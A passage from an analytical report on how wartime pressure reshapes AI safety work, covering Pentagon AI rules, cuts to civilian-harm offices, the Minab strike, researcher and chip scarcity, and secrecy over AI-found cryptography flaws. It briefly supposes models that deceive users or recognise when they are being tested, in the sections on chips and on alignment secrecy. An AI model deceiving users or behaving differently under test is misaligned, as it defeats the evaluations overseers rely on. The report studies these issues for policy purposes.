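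| Surveillance | Ban on tracking people solely for exercising rights such as free speech | Ban on unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Civil liberties | Oversight officials who report at least once a year, publicly where possible | Responsibility for commanders and agency heads; no reporting duty |
| Estimates of civilian casualties before a strike | Ban on using AI without rigorous testing and trained oversight | No specific rule |
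| Review before use | Risk assessment, realistic testing and, where practicable, an independent review | Testing by methods that the Pentagon, the NSA and the intelligence director write |
| Civilian testers | Lead role for the AI Safety Institute in voluntary, unclassified tests | No role; the commerce secretary is not among the addressees |

Biden's rules were weaker than the table suggests, especially for a country at war. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any minimum practice for a year at a time if following it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". During a war with China, officers could have made that argument almost daily. But they would have had to justify each waiver in writing and report it to the White House within three days. The Pentagon would also have had to publish a yearly total, so outsiders could have seen the protections weaken.

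Some of the lost review may return. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered a new policy for governing AI in national security systems and asked officials to keep it consistent, where appropriate, with the rules for civilian agencies. Those rules, from April 2025, require agencies to test high-impact AI and complete an impact assessment before using it.

### How specialists read the change

Biden routed tests of frontier models through a civilian standards body, but he also left each agency to test the systems it planned to use and told the NSA and the Energy Department to run their own classified tests. Trump kept the in-house testing but not the civilian testing. In Nguyen and Horowitz's commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen draws the contrast a little too sharply, writing that Biden used the civilian body while Trump brings testing in-house and makes assurance a term of the contract.

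In-house testers can see secret data and recreate the conditions of a mission, but they work for the buyer and test whether a system does what the buyer wants. Nguyen recognises that a standard's value depends on how well it can be checked, and he wants Congress to fund independent evaluation. He also wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into law, because the memorandum doesn't settle who decides what is lawful.

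Horowitz finds more continuity than change because both presidents made people in the chain of command responsible for what AI does, an approach experts from both parties have supported for years. That finding is true of the principle but less true of the procedures, since a commander can hardly answer for a system's effect on civilians if nobody has measured it.

EPIC objects mainly to that missing procedure. Biden gave agencies concrete steps to follow, and Trump replaced them with a general instruction to respect rights. EPIC also points out that parts of NSPM-11 protect the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections cover noncitizens in the United States too. This objection is weaker because the White House separately required AI to be consistent with the Constitution. The objection about procedure is hard to answer until the new governance policy appears.

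### Empty posts and a silent council

Written rules also need people to apply them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit, covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's general programme for making AI safe and trustworthy. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for the programme's central office, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 officials had filled three, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The department reported 378 uses of AI at that time.

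The council that coordinates the programme did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO they had been busy with other priorities, including guidance on generative AI. By April 2026, 29 of the programme's 64 planned lines of work were incomplete. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and deal with the staffing problem, but officials did not expect to fill the vacancies while they reorganised the office.

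GAO also asked ten parts of the military about one AI use each. Four reported no requirements that matched the Responsible AI principles, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). These answers show that some projects had gone ahead without the basic protections the Pentagon had promised since 2020, although ten cases cannot represent 378 uses.

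The programme's name has meanwhile taken on a new meaning. According to GAO, Hegseth "clarified" in his January strategy that Responsible AI should use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. This is a clear case of relabelling, because an office set up partly to restrain the use of AI now has to help remove restraints.

### The offices for preventing civilian deaths

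AI testers need the records that the Pentagon's civilian-harm offices produce, even though these are not AI offices. To measure how often a targeting system leads to civilian deaths, testers must have a reliable record of who died in each strike and why. Otherwise they can count only the errors that the military notices.

In August 2022 the department adopted a plan of 133 actions to prevent and respond to such deaths. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives. It had opened a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and a database for tracking harm was on track to begin operating that October. Then two senior officials proposed major changes. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but his subordinates acted as if he had. They stopped funding the database and holding steering committee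 meetings, and lost or reassigned many of the staff.

The Intercept (2026) reported that the centre shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the civilian-harm team at Central Command, which ran the war with Iran, shrank from ten people to one. The Pentagon has been developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments of civilian harm. The assistant could help a small team read more reports, but someone would have to check how often it wrongly dismissed one.

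The centre lost 78 per cent of its staff and the main weapons-testing office lost 76 per cent of its authorised posts, so the initial cuts were about equally deep for work that protects civilians and testing that protects soldiers. The weapons-testing office had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026. The civilian-harm offices showed no similar recovery, and in May 2025 the Pentagon had asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre, Army Times (2026) reported.

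In May 2026 the American commander of the war in Iran dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no way to corroborate reported strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept pointed out that the missing database could have been used to corroborate them.

### What the inquiries into Minab found

The military's main known inquiry into civilian deaths in the Iran campaign concerns the girls' school in Minab. In March 2026 investigators preliminarily found that American forces had hit the school, probably because of outdated targeting data. Just Security traced the error to the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had labelled the building a legitimate target back when it was part of a naval base. Satellite pictures show that between 2013 and 2016 the building gained a fence separating it from the base, bright paint and playgrounds, so the label had been wrong for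 about ten years. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

The final findings are harder to establish. The Associated Press (2026) reported that more than 120 days after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the results. *Release the Minab Report*, an opinion article in Truthdig, said that the Pentagon had finished its inquiry in June and withheld it from Congress. A bipartisan group of senators responded by moving to freeze three quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over this and other investigations into civilian harm.

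The early reports that blamed people are compatible with the later one that listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, told Military Times that the strike looked like a targeting failure rather than an AI malfunction, though he had no inside knowledge. But AI can contribute to such a failure without malfunctioning, either because officers trust a target list that software produced or because the software produces targets faster than a reduced staff can check them.

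Biden's rules required agencies to check the quality of their data and to guard against overreliance on AI. Those rules were apparently still in force when the missiles hit the school, because Trump rescinded them only three months later. The strike is therefore poor evidence against NSPM-11, but it does give good reason to think that rules accomplish little when an agency has lost the people who would apply them.

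### What protecting civilians is worth to an army

In the allocation model, societal-harm evaluation has no military payoff, but the American officers who dealt with civilian deaths would dispute that. Officials on the Joint Staff and in the combatant commands told the inspector general that cutting work on civilian deaths would reduce readiness and increase the risk to American personnel and to the success of missions. Commanders also warned that civilian deaths damage alliances, supply enemy propaganda and waste resources on avoidable incidents (The Washington Times, 2026).

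The best measurements come from Afghanistan. In 2010 Luke Condra, Joseph Felter and colleagues compared districts with similar histories of violence and estimated that a typical incident in which international forces killed civilians led to six additional insurgent attacks in the district over the next six weeks. They found no such effect in Iraq, so how much killing civilians sets back a military campaign depends on the war.

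Societal-harm evaluation would be cut less if the military placed even a modest value on it. At a score of 2, its share of the safety budget would fall from 18 to 12 per cent in war, compared with a fall from 16 to 4 per cent at a score of zero. Its share would stay level only if the military scored it at about 4.75, more than half the value the military places on reliability.

In a war over Taiwan, the value of testing targeting software would depend on which civilians were at risk. American forces would be defending the island's population, and they would depend on Japan and perhaps the Philippines for bases. Killing Taiwanese or Japanese civilians by mistake could make the United States lose the war, so tests that helped prevent such mistakes would be very valuable. American commanders would not have the same reason to avoid killing civilians on the Chinese mainland, although those deaths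 could make escalation more likely.

Tests for discrimination have some security value, though most commanders would see them as useless and a frightened country might drop them among the first. Suppose an AI system screens a million people with access to secrets, of whom 100 are spies. If it catches 99 per cent of the spies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, investigators will have to look into 99 spies and about 10,000 innocent people. If the error rate were higher for Americans of Chinese descent, many of those 10,000 would come from a group that the country badly needs for translation, engineering and intelligence work. Testing for such gaps in accuracy, as Biden's framework required, would save investigators time as well as protect innocent people.

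### Whether politics or war explains the cuts

A good objection to treating any of this as evidence about war is that the Pentagon was already planning to close the civilian-harm offices almost a year before the war with Iran. Ismay and Khan reported the plan in March 2025, in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*. Hegseth regarded the programme as "woke", and every top commander resisted his push to dismantle it, according to Raw Story's *'Bombs away!' Hegseth axed program that kept troops from killing civilians* (2026). He overruled senior officers who wanted to keep the offices, so the redirection claim, which implies that the military had no use for them, cannot be the whole explanation.

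The government AI institutes changed their remits in peacetime as well. In February 2025 Britain's Labour government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. In March, Wired reported that new instructions to researchers working with the American institute had dropped "AI fairness" and added a priority on reducing "ideological bias". The Commerce Department renamed that institute in June and told it to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Both countries kept misuse testing and dropped fairness, as the model predicts for war, so war cannot be the only cause of that pattern.

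Neglect also started before Hegseth arrived. The Responsible AI council stopped meeting in late 2024, under Biden. The inspector general found that the civilian-harm plan had suffered from slow hiring and weak direction from its steering committee, which did not decide until December 2024 which offices were mainly responsible for the plan's actions.

The objection is strong, but it overlooks that the year of the cuts was hardly peaceful. The Pentagon has acknowledged that American operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). More importantly, if fighting makes an army value civilian protection, the later war with Iran should have brought the offices back.

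The inspector general recommended a plan to comply with federal law on civilian harm, but the Pentagon's policy chief disagreed that he needed one. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reported that American officials stayed away from an allied meeting on protecting civilians in September 2026, held at NATO headquarters by a group that the United States had helped to found.

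A longer war might have a different effect. In Afghanistan, NATO forces set up a cell to track civilian casualties in 2008, seven years after the invasion. The next year their commander, General Stanley McChrystal, restricted air strikes because he thought killing civilians was losing the war. There are signs of a similar reaction now. In August, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported that the backlash over civilian deaths might lead to a partial restoration of the programme. A full restoration would take time, because the Pentagon would have to hire again and finish the database it stopped funding.

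## Who would do the work, with what chips, and who would see the results

The Pentagon could reverse its budget cuts in a day, but replacing the people it lost would take much longer. The same is true of AI safety work in general. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee studied how increases in government research spending affected the pay of American scientists and engineers. Much of any increase went into higher wages rather than extra research, because most research money goes on salaries and the number of trained researchers changes slowly. Wages rose most in fields close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Goolsbee concluded that estimates that ignore these wage rises may overstate the effect of research spending by 30 to 50 per cent. Wages also rose at companies without government money, which made their research more expensive.

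### A small pool of specialists

Alignment researchers are especially scarce. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's growth, estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, about 600 of them on technical problems. The estimate is rough, and the number has probably risen since. Reliability and security work draws on much larger professions, such as software testing and computer security, so it would be easier to expand with a wartime budget.

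Suppose the armed forces hired 200 of those 600 technical researchers, taking a third of the total off their current projects. If the number of remaining researchers grew by 20 per cent a year, replacing the 200 would take a little over two years. Lending the remaining researchers ordinary machine-learning engineers, as AICRAFT did, could help them get much more done, but they would still have to think of the experiments and judge the results.

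Many researchers would also object to some kinds of defence work. In 2019 Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Some 58 per cent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 per cent strongly opposed work on military logistics. In the same year Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked 160 AI professionals in the United States about working on Pentagon-funded projects. About 38 per cent felt positive, 39 per cent neutral and 24 per cent negative. The report, *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, takes its title from two of the answers. It found that respondents were more willing to help if the project had a humanitarian purpose.

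These surveys are seven years old and asked mostly about building military AI rather than testing it. An attack on Taiwan could also change many minds, as Pearl Harbor did. But the answers suggest that an army could quite easily find people to make supply software reliable and would have more trouble finding people to make weapons follow commands.

Refusals may also change who does the work without stopping it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone video, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse. Other companies took over, and Palantir's Maven Smart System later helped choose targets in Iran.

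The announcement of AICRAFT in early 2026 started a similar argument among people interested in alignment. One critic compared it to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. The critic argued that armed forces are the worst possible users of AI, and that aligning a model to an army only lets the army push it closer to dangerous limits. The critic wanted models to have firm principles of their own, such as respect for the law, and thought the timing especially bad because of American military action in Iran and Venezuela.

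Defenders of the project replied, as supporters of military funding generally do, that the Pentagon would go ahead anyway. They added that people who want a model to have good principles still need a method for instilling them, and pointed out that the Pentagon classed AICRAFT as basic research, like a grant from the National Science Foundation.

The point about basic research is weak, because the category describes how far the work is from use, not who will use it. The argument that the Pentagon would go ahead anyway is much stronger, but it leaves out what civilian projects lose when researchers leave them for army work. AICRAFT's short pilots displaced almost no other work, but a wartime programme would need people for years.

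Nationality might keep more researchers out of this work than conscience would. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and 37 per cent in the United States. A security clearance normally requires citizenship. Many of the researchers from China have become American citizens, but wartime officials might distrust even them.

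They have done so before. Qian Xuesen helped the US Army develop rockets during the Second World War. He lost his clearance in 1950, the year American and Chinese troops began fighting in Korea, because officials suspected him of having been a communist. After five years under restriction, he went to China, where he led the missile programme.

### Chips during a war over Taiwan

The researchers who remained would need the same chips for their experiments as everyone else in AI. In a 2024 study, the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group estimated that Taiwan had 69 per cent of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips in 2022, and South Korea had the other 31 per cent. They expected Taiwan's share to fall to 47 per cent by 2032 and the American share to reach 28 per cent.

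AI depends on Taiwan more than those figures suggest. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which earned about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2025, makes nearly all the leading AI processors. In October 2025 its Arizona factory began producing wafers for Nvidia's most advanced processors, but the wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, which joins each processor to its memory.

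During a war, the chips already in American data centres would keep running, but companies would stop getting the additional chips they had planned for. If a company had expected to double its chips every year, then after two years without deliveries it would have a quarter of the number it had planned. It would also lose some chips to wear. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 processors, it recorded 220 faults in processors and their memory in 54 days. At that rate, about 9 per cent of the processors would develop faults each year, though engineers could repair some of them.

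Safety research tends to do badly in the competition for chips, even in peacetime and when new chips are arriving. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the control of future AI systems a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then, a share it had chosen itself. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that, and OpenAI dissolved the team the same month.

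A chip shortage would hurt some experiments much more than others. A tester might need 7,500 trials for a model that usually recognises a test. If each trial occupied eight chips for an hour, the total would be 60,000 chip-hours, which a company with 100,000 chips could supply in 36 minutes. Retraining a large model several times to find out what made it deceptive might take 20,000 chips for a month, which is 14.4 million chip-hours, or 240 times as much. A company short of chips could therefore keep testing its models for misbehaviour while giving up most research into the causes.

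### Priority orders

In wartime the government could decide who gets the chips. Under the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, the Pentagon can put a priority rating on an order. A company must generally accept a rated order, fill it before unrated ones and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. The law protects the company from damages if filling the order makes it break another contract.

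An order rated DO takes precedence over unrated orders. A DX order, reserved for a few of the most urgent programmes, takes precedence over both. The Pentagon places about 300,000 rated orders a year, nearly all of them DO. The law covers services as well as goods, so a rated order could presumably be for time in a data centre.

These ratings would favour the safety work the military buys. A contractor testing a drone's vision software for the Pentagon could get a rating, but an AI company's alignment team could not give itself one, so its experiments would have the same priority as other unrated work, such as film recommendations. Suppose the company has 100,000 chips, uses 5,000 of them for safety research and loses 30,000 to rated orders. If every team lost the same share, safety would keep 3,500, but managers trying to keep up with rivals might cut safety by a much larger share than training.

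The government could prevent this. In 1942 American officials rated so many orders as high priority that a high rating no longer guaranteed delivery. That November the War Production Board announced a system that instead divided fixed quantities of steel, copper and aluminium among the agencies that needed them. The Defense Production Act includes a similar power to allocate scarce resources, so a president could set aside, say, 3 per cent of the country's AI computing for safety research. The computing plan that NSPM-11 ordered would be a natural place for this rule.

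In October 2023, President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act that required developers of the largest AI models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A chip shortage would also slow the training of more powerful models, which could give safety researchers extra time. This is the best argument that losing Taiwan's factories might not make AI more dangerous, but it depends on the American and Chinese governments accepting a slower race. American export controls have already forced Chinese companies to manage with fewer advanced chips, so China would probably lose less from a sudden halt in supply. American leaders who saw their advantage shrinking would be tempted to use every remaining chip to keep it.

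### The cryptography findings of 2026

Research protects only the people who learn of its results, even if it has plenty of staff and chips. Cryptography provided the clearest recent test of this. It protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems meant to be too hard for an attacker to solve.

AI companies at first published what they found. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that researchers had developed using one of its models. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a shortened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in operation.

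The companies treated their next discoveries differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Britain's cyber agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

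Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had also paused the cryptography research itself at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The NSA was considering further rules under which AI company staff might need government clearances for sensitive work of this kind, the agency might see any important finding first, and companies might have to limit what their customers could do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

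### For and against restriction

A simple inequality explains the case for secrecy. Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, proposed it for the threat from quantum computers. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the years needed to switch to safer encryption and z the years until an enemy can break the old kind. An enemy can record messages now and read them later, so the message is at risk if

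x + y > z

Suppose a message must stay secret for five years, switching to new encryption takes three years, and the enemy needs seven years to break the old encryption. The message is at risk because five plus three is eight, which is more than seven. If a public warning cuts the switch to half a year, the total falls to 5.5 years and the message is safe. But if someone publishes a method that lets the enemy break the old encryption in one year, the message is at risk however fast the switch is.

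By this reasoning, the best policy is to warn everyone publicly without revealing the method, which is roughly what the agencies and companies did. The warning had some effect. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned their own switch for several years away but moved it up to the first half of 2027, and Google and the software group Mozilla sped up theirs.

The government also had reason to worry about theft. According to VandeHei, the companies told officials that they had not broken encryption but might plausibly do so with enough computing power. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to make decisions about such work, though he called encryption "a little bit of special case".

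Warning without details causes problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting statements rattled markets for a week. And a bank that does not know which algorithms are weak cannot tell which of its systems to replace first.

Critics object more strongly to the pause than to the secrecy. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts careful disclosure but argues against slowing discovery. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and a government cannot keep mathematics inside one country or a few companies. Shafi Goldwasser won a Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products. In their joint statement, the two companies cited her argument that slowing research would not stop adversaries,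 even though Reuters reported that both had paused their own.

The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. That delay is about two thirds of the lead, though only for one line of research. The proposed clearances would also let only some of the companies' staff see the results. The other source said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work once the government classified it.

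Soghoian is probably right about the long run, but governments have kept mathematics secret long enough to be useful. In 1974 IBM researchers designing DES, a cipher for American government and business, discovered a powerful way to attack such ciphers. They strengthened DES against it and, at the NSA's request, told nobody. The method became public only in 1990, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it, so for 16 years DES protected its users against an attack the public didn't know about. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made DES easier to break by trying every key. Outsiders could not easily tell which of the agency's contributions had helped them.

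AI will probably shorten such periods. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, although they have not said whether the weaknesses were the same. Silence can also reveal a secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why and urged Stalin to start work on a bomb. The NSA gave foreign researchers a much plainer hint when it warned the public in December 2026.

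### Why secrecy would cost more in alignment

Cryptography is an unusually easy case because a replacement was ready, so people could act on the warning without understanding the flaw. If researchers found that a common training method taught models to deceive their users, a warning without details would help much less. Other companies would need to know how to detect the deception and train it away.

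Those companies include Chinese ones, and Americans would be safer if Chinese developers also kept control of their models. The United States has shared safety ideas with an enemy before. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the new locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Sharing the general idea of a lock revealed little about the weapons, but sharing a method for controlling an AI model might reveal much more, since the same method could make the model more useful to an army.

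One prospective applicant to AICRAFT asked who would own a project's code and what approvals a researcher would need before publishing the results. A researcher deciding whether to leave civilian work for a wartime programme should want those answers in the contract, because a government can classify results after the work has begun.

### What wartime research left behind

The best historical argument for optimism comes from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which organised much of American research in the Second World War. Its director, the engineer Vannevar Bush, placed more than 2,000 contracts with universities and companies, worth roughly half a billion dollars at the time, for work ranging from radar and rockets to malaria drugs. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) note that the OSRD worked on a far wider set of problems than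 the Manhattan Project, which people who want to repeat the wartime effort often have in mind. They add that the OSRD also did much to change civilian life.

In *America, Jump-Started* (2023), the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat measured how much of this lasted. They collected data on every invention the office had funded, then compared postwar patenting in the places and technologies that had received more of the money with patenting in those that had received less. The funded areas grew into centres of their technologies, with more high-tech companies and jobs, and the effects lasted until at least the 1970s. They seem to have lasted because inventors and companies benefited from working near one another, so early growth led to more growth.

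The results in medicine are closer to the question about safety. Gross and Sampat, in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, used records of all the contracts placed by the OSRD's medical committee. Research on the subjects the committee had supported grew quickly after the war, especially on new subjects. Decades later, research on the new subjects was still about 60 per cent higher as a result, and research on established subjects just under 20 per cent higher, according to NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II*. If the redirection claim is right, wartime money for AI would similarly create fields that civilians later use.

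The medical results during the war were mixed. The committee helped bring penicillin into mass production, and American pharmacies could sell it to civilians from March 1945. Hundreds of chemists tried to make penicillin synthetically, but nobody succeeded until 1957. The malaria programme tested about 14,000 compounds, and its best drug, chloroquine, came too late to help most of the soldiers it was meant for.

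Vannevar Bush told the president in July 1945 that the country had largely suspended basic research and that military service had interrupted the training of a generation of scientists. He cited estimates that the war had reduced the number of bachelor's degrees in science and technology by about 150,000 and would leave the country short about 17,000 people with advanced degrees by 1955. A similar gap could badly hurt alignment, a small field that depends on newcomers to grow.

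Comparing funded and unfunded fields also can't show whether total research grew. If radar research grew partly because physicists left other subjects, the gap between radar and those subjects would widen even if the total amount of research stayed the same. Total research spending did rise enormously, so the OSRD is a poor guide to a war in which the safety budget stays level or shrinks.

Secrecy delayed the benefits to civilians. In a separate study, Gross examined about 11,000 American patent applications that the government ordered inventors to keep secret during the war. The orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended, but they also delayed products and discouraged other inventors from building on the work. Companies moved their patenting away from the affected fields until at least 1960. The government lifted nearly all the orders after the war, which helps explain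 why so much still reached civilians.

AI safety might differ because the danger could arrive before the files open. Penicillin was just as useful to a civilian in 1946 as it would have been in 1943, at least to one who was still alive. A method for keeping control of an AI model is useful only if it reaches the developer before control is lost. Suppose the chance of an irreversible disaster is the same every year. The table gives the chance that a secret method comes out in time to help:

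| Yearly chance of disaster | Released after 2 years | Released after 5 years | Released after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 20% | 64% | 33% | 11% |

The wartime precedent holds up well if the danger is remote, and a five-year delay then does little harm, but if the danger is close, most of the later benefit is lost. A method released after two years would come after the 18-month race in Gan's model had ended. A method designed for the models of 2027 may also not work on those of 2032.

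The Second World War ended in total victory, after which the United States had much less to hide from its defeated enemies. A war between two nuclear powers would more likely end in a truce, with both sides still racing to build better AI and slow to declassify what they had learned.
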